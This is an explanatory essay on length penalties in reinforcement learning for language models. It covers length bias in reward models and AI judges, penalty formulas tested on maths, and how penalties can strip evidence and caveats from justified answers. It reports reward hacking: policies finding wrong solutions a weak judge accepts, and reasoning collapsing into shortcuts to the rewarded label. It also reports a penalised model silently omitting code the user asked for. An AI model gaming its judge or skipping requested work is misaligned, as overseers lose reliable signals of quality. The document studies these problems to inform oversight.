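# Length penalties on answers that include their own reasoning, and why such answers are hard to oversee

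## Length, reward and the judging of answers that argue for themselves

A length penalty reduces a language model's training reward as its output gets longer. Developers add one because reinforcement learning often pushes models towards longer answers, which cost more to produce, take more time to read, and are not always better. The penalty is easiest to defend when the result can be checked without the surrounding text, as with a sum. It is harder to defend for a justified answer, meaning a natural-language answer whose visible text includes the reasoning or evidence offered for it. The penalty applies equally to any padding in that text and to material that may be the reader's only basis for judging the answer.

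### Training against a reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already write passable text. The model under training, called the policy, reads a prompt and writes several answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers like the high scorers more probable and answers like the low scorers less so. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. Because the reward contains no information about why an answer did well, training reinforces whatever the high scorers had in common, including length if they happened to be long.

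A verifiable reward comes from checking the output against a known answer, a test or a proof checker. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, for example, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a maths answer a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and −1 if it did not. The check is reliable, but it ignores the working. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a lucky guess with invented steps can therefore earn the full reward.

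Most questions that people put to a chatbot have no answer key. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, starts from the admission that nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots, so developers train on a proxy. The usual proxy is a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, set out the recipe. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model R then learns scores under which the probability that answer A beats answer B is

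exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

so that only the difference between the two scores matters. The policy trains to maximise R, minus a charge for drifting too far from the model it started as.

The remaining source of reward is an AI judge, a language model prompted or trained to assess another model's answer. Training on its verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The judge often uses a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave each medical or scientific question a list of weighted criteria. The judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

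All of these can lead to reward hacking, which means gaining measured reward without gaining the quality the reward was meant to measure. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on maths problems using only the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. The researchers had the true answers, which were hidden from the judge. The reward kept climbing while the share of correct final answers peaked and then fell, because the policy had found wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right is its false acceptance rate. A rate measured before training may be a poor guide to the rate afterwards, because the policy has had thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses.

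### How length gets into the reward

Length bias is the tendency of a judge or reward model to score longer answers higher regardless of quality. It probably begins with human raters, who find complex answers hard to evaluate. Wang and colleagues describe them as taking length for a sign of thoroughness, even where a short answer would serve better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts that longer answers are therefore over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets. A reward model trained on those choices learns to use length as a cue, and a policy trained to raise the score starts to write longer answers.

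Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward from training comes from longer answers. One of their datasets, WebGPT, contains human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Training on it increased the average output from 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) to 230. When they compared outputs of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. Few of the outputs overlapped in length, but only 15% of the gain remained in a more conservatively trained version with more overlap. They then discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy for approaching a target length. Simulated raters preferred the result to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for standard training.

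The result reflects badly on the reward models of the time, although these were small models by present standards, and the simulated raters were themselves language models that may have preferred longer answers. The effect also varied by task, and on technical questions from Stack Exchange, about half of the gain remained after the comparison.

AI judges have not solved the problem. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), training on health questions under several AI judges made answers much longer. Under one judge they averaged 2,930 characters, while a lighter form of fine-tuning reached almost the same reward with 1,058. Rubrics may also contribute to the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that 90.2% of the rubric weight in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, and an answer that includes more things is usually longer.

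A correlation between length and score does not settle whether a judge is biased. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges tested, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But across whole sets of answers by different models, those averaging about 230 characters scored 0.875 and those averaging about 520 scored 0.868. The longer answer to a given question tended to cover more of the rubric, and the judges were rewarding that coverage. Singhal and colleagues also allow that length may sometimes reflect real information.

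Reward models rely on several flawed features at once, including length and agreement with the user, and each carries some signal about quality. If a correction removes one feature, such as length, from the reward, optimisation can shift to another. This shift is called bias substitution.

### What a penalty can shorten

Suppose a tenant gives a model her forty-page lease and asks whether she may rent out the spare room. The answer begins with the verdict that she may, for up to six months. It then quotes clause 14, which lets her "take in a lodger" for no longer than that. It infers that the ban on subletting in clause 11 does not apply, because clause 2 defines a lodger as anyone who pays to share the flat with the tenant, and a student in the spare room fits that definition. It ends with the caveat that Schedule C, which is missing from her copy, may set a shorter limit.

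The model may have written several pages before its answer, going through the clauses and trying one reading of "lodger" before dropping it for another. This text is called the chain of thought. A judge may or may not see it; the judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues saw only the visible response. The quotation, the inference and the caveat make up the visible justification. The answer could easily contain padding too, such as a sentence repeating the question, a remark that leases are important documents, or the verdict restated at the end.

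Cutting each of these has a different effect. A shorter chain of thought saves computation and may reduce accuracy, but a judge who never saw it loses nothing. Cutting the padding does no harm. Cutting the quotation may leave the verdict just as correct, but the tenant can then confirm it only by reading the lease. Cutting the caveat changes the answer to an unconditional yes.

A penalty on total tokens counts thinking, justification and padding together. Zeng and colleagues separated the thinking from the answer by having their policy write each between different tags. On open-ended prompts, where a reward model supplied the score, the answers grew longer without much reasoning behind them. So the researchers penalised answers for outgrowing the thinking, and added another penalty for answers that were too long. They left both penalties out of the reward for maths and science questions with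 known answers. With the tags, a penalty can treat the chain of thought differently from the answer, but the tags don't mark where justification ends and padding begins within the answer, which is the boundary that matters for the lease.

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 17 × 24 is 408, whether the working takes a line or a page. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used school maths problems, where correctness is similarly independent of length, to test whether verbosity alone changed which answer a reward model picked. It compared incorrect answers with concise correct ones and with wordy correct ones averaging 477 words. An older reward model favoured the wordy versions, while some newer ones had overcorrected and penalised wordiness.

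The experiment isolates the effect of length because it holds correctness fixed. Nobody can lengthen or shorten the lease answer as freely. Removing the inference would make the answer worse, even if the verdict still held, because the tenant needed the support as well. An experimenter could vary only the padding, but someone would first have to decide which sentences were padding, and that already requires a judgement about quality.

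### Testing a judge who is weaker than the model

The tenant's position is a small version of a larger problem. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge, human or AI, reliably supervise a more capable model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) also require that the supervision keep working once models reach broadly human-level performance. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) requires an oversight method to turn the weaker judge's verdicts into a usable training signal for the stronger model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists debate, in which models argue against each other before the judge, self-critique, in which a model looks for faults in its own output, and several other proposed methods.

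Experimenters usually test such a method on questions whose answers they know, because the judge may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. They keep the answers from the judge and use them only for marking. Bowman and colleagues built on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra known as sandwiching, which picks tasks where the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the outcome at the end. To keep the experiment simple, the team used existing answer labels in place of the experts.

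One of their two tasks resembles the lease example. It used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on an AI assistant they knew could be wrong. On this task and on a set of exam questions, they beat the assistant working alone by about 10 percentage points and improved on their unaided scores by up to 36 points. The trial was small, with 100 questions and results from four participants per task. Participants could also question the assistant as they liked, which a judge scoring a finished answer during training usually cannot do.

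Recent work often uses an AI judge instead of a human. Kenton and colleagues used a smaller, frozen model as the judge. It could solve about two thirds of the maths problems itself, and the policy they trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Some experiments with QuALITY widen the gap further by hiding the story from the judge, so that only the debaters can quote from it. Whether the judge can see the source seems to affect the results a good deal, according to the summary of earlier trials in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

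Testing a judge on questions with known answers has limits. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that developers would train on labels where they exist, and they list summarising long documents among the tasks without them. Their judge also had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. Applied to the lease, such a test would show whether the judge accepted the right verdict, but not whether the answer misquoted clause 14 or left out a caveat.

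### The problem in two parts

A length penalty needs a separate measure of quality to balance it. For answers that include their own reasoning, that measure is the score of a judge who relies on the same text the penalty shortens.

A length penalty needs a balancing measure on any task. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why a plain penalty fails even for a model that reasons its way to a search query. A short output may mean that the case was obvious, or that the model guessed something popular and ignored the input. A long one may be redundant, or may contain an inference the task required. As the penalty continued, the reasoning disappeared faster than the model could keep its queries tied to the input, and the developers concluded that they needed a separate quality gate. For 17 × 24, the answer key is that gate. If the penalty removes working that the model needed, wrong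 results start to appear and the reward drops, however short the answers are.

The lease question has no answer key. Suppose the length penalty leads the policy to drop the inference about lodgers, so that the judge sees only a verdict and a quotation. If a demanding judge marks the answer down, the effect on the reward depends on how heavily the lower mark counts against the words saved. If a trusting judge accepts the answer, the reward rises, and nothing in the training data shows that the answer has become harder to check. The trusting judge might also accept a wrong verdict that a stated inference would have exposed.

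Leaving length unpenalized does not make judges reliable either. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against rubrics, its answers became more complete but less factually correct and less concise. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original.

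In *Judging the Judges*, an explicit length penalty kept the health answers short with no loss of reward. This is the most encouraging result for length penalties on answers that include their own reasoning, but it is hard to interpret. The reward would have been the same whether the penalty removed only padding or also removed reasons and caveats that the rubric gave no credit for.

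## How a length penalty works when correctness can be checked

The usual reward for a maths problem with an answer key doesn't depend on length. In an example from *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a correct answer earns the same reward at 50 tokens as at 2,000. Such training doesn't discourage a model from working through an easy sum several times. A length penalty gives the longer of two correct answers a lower reward, and most of the text it removes is chain of thought.

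### A fixed price per token

The simplest penalty deducts the same amount for every token. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) tried one on Flawed Fictions, a yes-or-no task about stories. The penalty was 0.5 points times the output's length as a fraction of the maximum. If the maximum were 2,000 tokens, a 400-token output would lose 0.1 points and a 2,000-token output would lose 0.5. The model's answers improved, and its outputs took less compute to produce.

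A charge on every output falls on wrong answers too. When all the attempts at a problem are wrong, the shortest gets the best score, so training pushes the model towards giving up early on problems it can't yet solve. Some developers therefore charge only correct answers. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a version that amounts to

R = 1 − c × length if the answer is correct, and R = 0 if it is wrong,

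where c is a small price per token. With c at 0.0001, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns 0.6. A correct answer of 10,000 tokens earns nothing, the same as a wrong guess, and a longer one earns less than the guess. The designer has to set c low enough for the longest answer that the hardest problem might need, and a price that low may do little on easy problems.

### Scaling the penalty within a group of attempts

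Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found a way to cap the deduction. The policy makes several attempts at each problem, and the answer key sorts them into right and wrong. The trainer then takes the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct attempts and works out how far each one lies from the mean:

z = (length − mean) / standard deviation.

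The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns this into a number between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 to an attempt of average length, less to a shorter one and more to a longer one. The reward is

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)),

where accuracy is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the penalty, from 0 up to but not including 1.

Suppose α is 0.4 and the policy makes four attempts at a problem. Three are correct, with a mean length of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of about 163.

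| Attempt | Tokens | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | −1.22 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Correct | 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Correct | 1,200 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Wrong | 300 | – | – | 0 |

The wrong attempt is by far the shortest, but it scores 0 because the reward is multiplied by accuracy. Only attempts that match the answer key can earn credit for being short. The logistic function stays below 1, so the deduction stays below α and every correct attempt scores above 1 − α, which is 0.6 here. Even a correct attempt of 50,000 tokens would score higher than any wrong one.

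The scaling also keeps the penalty from growing on problems that need more reasoning. Correct attempts ten times as long, at 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, would earn the same rewards of 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69.

Training then compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts in the group. The longest correct attempt has a reward of 0.69, above the other three's average of 0.57, so training makes attempts like it more likely. Without the wrong attempt, the other two would average 0.85, and training would make attempts like the longest one less likely. The length penalty therefore pushes the model to be brief mostly on problems it already solves reliably.

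Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way for only 100 steps. The trained model used about half as many tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with similar accuracy. It used 30% fewer tokens on the harder MATH problems, where it lost about 1% in accuracy, and 16% fewer on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where its accuracy rose slightly.

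The floor ensures that a correct attempt always outscores a wrong one, but training favours the method with the higher average reward. Suppose a thorough method is right 95% of the time and earns 0.69 when it is, while a quick method is right 85% of the time and earns 0.91. The thorough method averages 0.66 and the quick one 0.77, so training will favour the quick method even though it is wrong more often. Arora and Zanette analyse a highly simplified setting in which shortening the reasoning doesn't reduce accuracy. They assume that the model is able to produce a correct response to every problem and can learn to give that response every time. But real models often solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others.

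### Why accuracy can still fall

Simple penalties often do reduce accuracy, even with an answer key. Peng and colleagues blame two features of the linear version. One is the average against which training compares each attempt. If n of the G attempts in a group are correct, and the correct ones have an average length of L, a correct attempt beats the group's average reward by

(1 − n/G) − c × (length − (n/G) × L).

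The formula compares the attempt's length with only a fraction of L, because the wrong attempts contribute nothing to the average. Suppose c is 0.0001 and two of eight attempts are correct, both 4,000 tokens long. Each is as long as the average correct attempt, but the formula compares it with 1,000 tokens and penalizes it for the other 3,000. Their advantage over the group falls from 0.75 to 0.45, so the model learns less from its rare successes on a hard problem.

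This calculation leaves out a step in the training algorithm they analyse, which is to divide every advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. In the example above, that division would cancel the loss, because the penalty shrinks all the rewards by the same proportion. When the correct attempts differ in length, the division cancels only part of the loss, but the effect is probably still smaller than the formula gives.

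Their other explanation is that a single penalty per token can't suit every problem. Hard problems need long working, so answers to them receive the largest deductions, while the same penalty is too small to remove much repetition from answers to easy ones.

The results only partly fit this. Peng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths with the linear penalty and compared it with a version trained without one. On AIME 2025, the penalised model scored 23.3% and the unpenalised model scored 25.0%. On the much easier GSM8K, the penalised model scored 76.1% and averaged 421 tokens of output, while the unpenalised model scored 85.1% and averaged 1,921. Accuracy fell most on the easiest problems, where a fixed penalty was expected to be too weak.

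Their remedy compares each correct attempt's length only with those of other correct attempts, and multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that were correct, so that harder problems get a smaller penalty. The model scored 85.0% on GSM8K and 26.5% on AIME 2025, with shorter outputs than the unpenalised version on both. Without the adjustment for difficulty, the AIME score fell to 21.9%. With the adjustment, but with wrong attempts included in the length comparison, it was 25.4%. The adjustment for difficulty seems to have done most to protect accuracy on hard problems, although AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points.

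In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation. They cut output off at a length limit, which is about the crudest penalty available, and changed other parts of the reinforcement learning, for instance by normalising rewards across a whole batch of problems. Output fell by over 70%, and accuracy was higher than with any earlier method they compared. They conclude that poor optimisation had caused the accuracy losses and that more elaborate penalties were unnecessary. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* still lists as an open question why penalties on correct answers alone resist collapse.

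The disagreement is mostly about engineering. It is possible only because answer keys let everyone involved see when accuracy has dropped, and by how much.

### Easing the penalty on hard problems

A penalty that relaxes on hard problems needs a measure of difficulty. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, used the solve rate, the share of attempts at a problem that were correct. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model on five kinds of task that a program can check, including maths, programming and logic puzzles.

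Their standard penalty is zero until an output comes close to the maximum length, then rises steadily to one point at the limit. If the limit were 16,000 tokens and the penalty began at 12,000, an output of 14,000 tokens would lose 0.5. For correct attempts, the difficulty-aware version multiplies this penalty by the problem's solve rate. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, a correct attempt of 14,000 tokens still loses 0.5, but if only two succeed, it loses 0.125. The penalty isn't reduced for wrong attempts or for attempts that hit the limit unfinished, which stops the model from using all the available tokens on problems it can't solve.

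The researchers also trained a model with the standard penalty and kept everything else the same. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of output tokens in brackets. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro covers a broad range of subjects, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | Before this training | Standard penalty | Scaled by solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
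| AIME 2025 | 73.3% (16,600) | 71.7% (11,100) | 78.3% (11,300) |
| GPQA | 68.8% (10,500) | 68.9% (4,500) | 69.8% (5,800) |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.4% (3,500) | 75.6% (1,500) | 77.3% (1,900) |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.4% (14,900) | 67.7% (7,000) | 70.8% (7,400) |

On the hardest AIME problems, the model with the scaled penalty wrote more than its counterpart and was more accurate, at 22% compared with 10%. The AIME figures are noisy, and the comparison used only one base model, but accuracy was higher on all four tests with a modest increase in tokens.

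Pardinas and colleagues also examined how the AIME reasoning became shorter. They had another model divide the text into steps. The number of steps was about the same as before training, but each step in the correct responses had roughly 35% fewer tokens, so much of the reduction apparently came from tighter wording.

In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat an answer's length as a sign of the problem's difficulty. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus that shrinks as the answer grows, and a wrong one earns 0. With a bonus of 4 divided by the square root of the length, cutting a correct answer from 600 tokens to 300 raises the reward by about 0.07, while cutting one from 10,000 to 7,000 raises it by less than 0.01. Ling and colleagues argue that Arora and Zanette's scaling keeps pushing long answers to be shorter, because it spreads the rewards just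 as widely at 10,000 tokens as at 1,000. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.7% with 9,056 tokens, compared with 48.7% and 9,721 tokens for Arora and Zanette's penalty. The method's weakness is that an answer can also be long because the model is rambling.

Other designs adjust the penalty as training proceeds. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one by Su and Cardie that changes the penalty's strength according to the model's current accuracy. Another, Light-R1, limits the bonus for short correct answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training.

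The solve rate and the running accuracy both come from the answer key. A developer without an answer key can't use the gate or the best measures of difficulty.

### Side effects beyond the training problems

A length penalty can change a model's behaviour elsewhere even when its accuracy on maths stays the same. In early 2026, two researchers applied Arora and Zanette's reward to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 maths problems, with eight attempts at each. The penalty applied to the combined length of the chain of thought and the answer. With α = 0.4, accuracy on AIME 2025 held steady, but each checkpoint was tested with only one attempt per problem, so the test could easily have missed a small drop.

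They then gave Qwen3-4B a 2,500-token text containing one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model checked the text word by word and answered correctly 94% of the time. After 100 steps of training with the penalty, it answered correctly 84% of the time. In half of the failures, it had checked a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. The difference is tentative because it rests on about 100 runs of each model, but it is what we would expect from the arithmetic of quick and thorough methods. The trained model went back to checking word by word when it was told to think step by step, so training had changed its choice of method without removing the ability.

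A stranger shortcut appeared in programming tasks that asked the model to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. On two of these tasks, the most heavily penalised version often stopped just before the function's original position and left out all the code after it, none of which needed changing. When the researchers rearranged the block so that a later part did need an edit, performance recovered completely. The model had done the essential work but skipped the copying, which the user had also asked for. An AI judge reading the chain of thought found no sign that the model had decided to skip it.

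On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the penalised models' visible answers included more refusals that were terse and fewer that gave reasons, though the overall refusal rate changed only slightly. On 100 ordinary chat prompts, an AI judge found no clear difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or amount of information.

The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought gave the hint as a reason. This became more common as the length penalty got stronger, which was the most surprising result because mentioning the hint takes extra words.

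Arora and Zanette had reported a fall. According to the later researchers, the two tests measured different things. The earlier one searched for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so a chain of thought passed if it merely mentioned the hint. The later one required a statement that the answer depended on the hint. A model might write that the professor prefers B, add that it must work the problem out itself, and then choose B. Only the keyword search would count that as an admission. Shorter reasoning has less room for passing mentions, so mentions could fall while admissions rose.

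The later researchers checked this on Arora and Zanette's models. After trying different positions for the hint in the prompt, they closely reproduced the earlier figures with the keyword search on all but one version. Under the stricter test, admissions rose as the penalty increased on those models too.

They have no convincing explanation for the rise in admissions. In some ranges of length, models already admitted to using a hint more often in shorter outputs, but the change in length doesn't explain about 59% of the increase for the most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B. The finding is mildly reassuring about chains of thought in small models, but it concerns only one kind of admission, and a model can admit to using a hint without giving a good argument for its answer.

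### When the answer is a list

The penalties above mostly shortened the reasoning behind an answer. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) dealt with answers that themselves grew longer. They trained medical models to answer a question with a ranked list of possibilities, as a doctor might when a diagnosis is uncertain.

One of their rewards gave full marks if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the list. A model with forty plausible diagnoses could therefore list all forty without penalty. Another divided the mark by the position of the correct answer, so a correct answer in third place scored a third of a point. This encourages the model to put likely answers first, but items after the correct one still don't lower the score. Under these rewards, four of the models produced lists averaging more than 700 items. The researchers suspect that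 the models had started repeating themselves and become less likely to stop.

A penalty on the number of items curbed the over-long lists, but its effect on other kinds of question was uneven. The main model, trained with the position-based reward, got 18% of ordinary multiple-choice questions right without the penalty and between 34% and 38% right at the five penalty strengths from 0.1 to 0.9. AlphaMed, which had not been writing enormous lists even without a penalty, got 38% right without one and 22% with one.

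Removing a repeated item from a list, or the seven-hundredth item, is as harmless as removing a restated sum, but removing the third may not be. Taveekitworachai and colleagues re-examined 1,149 medical questions for which experts had listed several valid answers. They found 43 lists that had been marked wrong under the original answer key even though they contained an answer the experts accepted. If the key includes only the first of two valid diagnoses, a training penalty on the number of items applies to the second as it would to any surplus item. The model could drop the second diagnosis, keep its full mark for correctness and incur a smaller length penalty.

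A safe length penalty needs an independent check on correctness, and it must fall on text that can be removed without harming what the check is meant to protect. The chain of thought behind a maths answer usually meets this second condition, because the result can be checked against the answer key without it. A list of diagnoses meets it only to the extent that the key covers every item worth keeping. Peng and colleagues limit their claims to tasks where correctness is "binary and verifiable", and leave open-ended writing to others. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* found that a flat penalty per token worked surprisingly well on yes-or-no questions, but suggests that the same penalty may be difficult to balance when the output is a long piece of writing.

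## What a length penalty removes from a justified answer

When the policy drops a sentence from a justified answer, the answer gets shorter, and the judge's score can change too. Training will tend to remove sentences that raise the score by less than they increase the length penalty, so which sentences remain depends mainly on what the judge rewards.

### The price of a passage

Suppose, as a first approximation, that the judge's score is the sum of what each passage adds to it. A passage that adds v points and takes up n tokens, under a penalty of λ points per token, contributes

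v − λ × n

to the reward. The policy gains by keeping the passage only if this is positive, which means that

v / n > λ.

A penalty of λ therefore removes every passage whose value to the judge's score, v, is less than λ per token. A passage's value to someone checking whether the answer is true may be quite different.

This time, the tenant who asked whether she could rent out her spare room also gets a confident rationale, perhaps that no reasonable landlord could object to a quiet student. All the numbers in the table are invented.

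| Passage | Tokens | Points added | Points per token | λ = 0.015 | λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 10 | +3.0 | 0.300 | kept | kept |
| Confident rationale | 20 | +1.0 | 0.050 | kept | kept |
| Quotation from the lease | 40 | +0.8 | 0.020 | kept | cut |
| Restatement of the verdict | 25 | +0.3 | 0.012 | cut | cut |
| Caveat about Schedule C | 15 | −0.1 | −0.007 | cut | cut |

Without a penalty, the highest-scoring answer contains everything except the caveat. With a penalty of 0.015 points per token, the restatement adds 0.3 points but loses 0.375, so the highest-scoring answer omits it. That answer keeps the quotation, which adds 0.8 points and loses 0.6, as the developer wanted. At 0.03 points per token, the penalty on the quotation rises to 1.2 points, so the highest-scoring answer omits that too. The tenant then gets 30 tokens of verdict and reassurance, without any text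 from the lease to check them against.

The judge never rewarded the caveat, so a length penalty isn't the original reason for losing it, but it adds to the pressure to leave it out. Including the caveat lowers an answer's reward by 0.1 points without a length penalty and by 0.325 points with a penalty of 0.015.

Any penalty between 0.012 and 0.02 per token would remove the restatement and keep the quotation. The developer can't find that range from the judge's scores, even with a separate score for every passage, because the scores don't show that the passage earning 0.02 per token is evidence and the one earning 0.012 is padding. Someone has to know that the quoted clause settles the question, and that person would already know most of the answer.

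The safe band also changes from one question to the next. Suppose the tenant then asks about her deposit, and the clause that answers her question is 120 tokens long. If the judge gives the quotation 1.2 points, it earns 0.01 per token. A friendly restatement of 25 tokens that earns half a point is worth 0.02 per token. Any penalty large enough to remove the restatement also removes the quotation, so this question has no safe band. The penalty of 0.015 that worked on the first question would remove the quotation here but keep the restatement.

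### Where the sum breaks down

A real judge's score for one passage depends on the others. A demanding judge might give the verdict only 1 point instead of 3 when no quotation supports it. Dropping the quotation would then lose 2.8 points, or 0.07 per token, so the quotation would survive both penalties in the table. Length penalties have the best chance of preserving the evidence in justified answers if judges mark down unsupported claims so heavily that cutting the evidence loses more points than the shorter length saves.

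A length penalty can remove a necessary step if the judge treats it as redundant. The argument for letting the room needs both clause 14, which permits a lodger, and clause 2, which defines one, but a less careful judge might accept the argument with only one of them. The policy could then drop the other with almost no loss in score, even though the argument fails without it.

The policy can also rewrite a passage instead of keeping or deleting it, which the calculation leaves out. "Clause 14 allows this" takes about six tokens. If the judge gives that phrase 0.5 points, replacing the quotation with it loses 0.3 points and saves 34 tokens, which raises the total score at any penalty above about 0.009 points per token. That threshold is below the entire range of penalties that looked safe. The short reference still lets the tenant look up clause 14, but until she does, she has to trust that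 the clause exists and that the answer describes it correctly.

Training also doesn't score each passage separately. It compares whole answers, some with the quotation and some without, and the differences between them are noisy, so a passage close to the threshold might last a long time. The arithmetic gives only the direction of the pressure, and experiments are needed to show how strong it is.

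### Explanations that disappeared

Explanations can shrink during training even without a length penalty. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether content broke a policy. The model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a true-or-false label. When the reward depended only on the label, the reasoning shrank during training from about 250 words to under 50, and some of what remained had no substance and only led up to the label.

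Only the label earned any reward. The other passages were neither rewarded nor penalized, so we would expect their length to drift, which doesn't explain why they collapsed. Liu and colleagues interpret the collapse as reward hacking, in which the model found a shortcut to the label. A length penalty would have given the model another reason to take that shortcut.

The team also measured factual errors in the reasoning, using an AI judge and a separate model that detects unsupported claims. The error rate fell during training, but they found no real improvement in how well the model grounded its statements. They attribute most of the fall to the model making fewer of them. For example, suppose one claim in ten is wrong and the errors are independent. An explanation with ten claims then has a 65% chance of containing at least one error, while an explanation with two claims has a 19% chance.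 The shorter explanation looks far more accurate, although each claim is just as likely to be wrong. A study of how a length penalty affects accuracy would therefore have to count errors per claim.

The Meta experiment had no length penalty, but *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* includes a controlled trial of one, on the model that predicts a shopper's next search query. Several queries can be reasonable for the same shopper, so the developers used a quality score rather than marking each prediction right or wrong. The score combined agreement with the search the shopper actually made, support in the shopper's recent behaviour, and marks from an AI judge that wasn't given the length of the reasoning. The developers trained several versions of the model from the same starting point, changing only the reward.

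| Reward | Median reasoning, in tokens | Overall quality | Grounding | Logic | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 62 | 73.2% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Quality minus a plain length penalty | 0 | 64.8% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Penalty only on good queries, above a fixed budget | 42 | 74.0% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Final design | 14 | 78.6% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Partway through training, the plain penalty seemed to be working, with quality at 72.8% and a median of six tokens of reasoning. By the end, only 0.2% of outputs contained any explicit reasoning, and the queries had lost much of their connection to what the shopper had been doing. They were still better worded than the queries from the model trained on quality alone, so a judge who focused mainly on wording would have preferred this model.

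The final design penalized only reasoning that went over a length budget. It based the budget on the shorter good attempts at the same case and gave no extra reward for going below it. The penalty reduced the quality score by a percentage, so that a short, poor query couldn't score higher than a good one.

To test which parts of the reasoning were useful, the developers gave the model ready-made rationales and measured how closely its queries matched the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.228 with no rationale, 0.315 with a short one that gave only the evidence from the shopper's behaviour, and 0.310 with a full one in five stages. Removing the evidence from the full rationale lowered the score most, while removing the list of candidate interpretations made little difference. Much of the full rationale could therefore be cut, as long as the evidence stayed. The full rationale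 helped much more on ambiguous cases than on obvious ones.

This trial doesn't show what would happen to the lease answer. The reasoning that disappeared was hidden from the shopper and served only to improve the query. The developers could also repair the damage because their quality score depended on a real search and a record of real behaviour, both outside the model's text. The tenant's judge might have nothing comparable.

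### Early attempts to correct for length

If judges and reward models put the wrong price on passages, the obvious remedy is to correct the prices. The first systematic attempts had little success. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried a range of measures against length on three datasets, and none of them worked on all three. Their explicit length penalty added

(1 − length / N) × σ

to the reward, where N was a length they didn't want outputs to exceed and σ was the recent spread of the rewards. On two of the datasets, training failed altogether, in the sense that the reward didn't rise. On the third, which consisted of conversations, the average output was 72 tokens, compared with 94 under standard training. Simulated raters preferred the shorter answers only 44% of the time.

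They also rebalanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This produced their best result. On technical questions, the average output fell from 257 tokens to 148, and simulated raters preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT's open questions, however, the reward model trained on balanced data agreed with human choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On the conversations, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed.

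These reward models relied so heavily on length that removing its influence probably left too weak a signal to train on. The failures are now mainly of historical interest, but they explain why later researchers tried to separate length that improves an answer from length that doesn't.

### Separating length from quality

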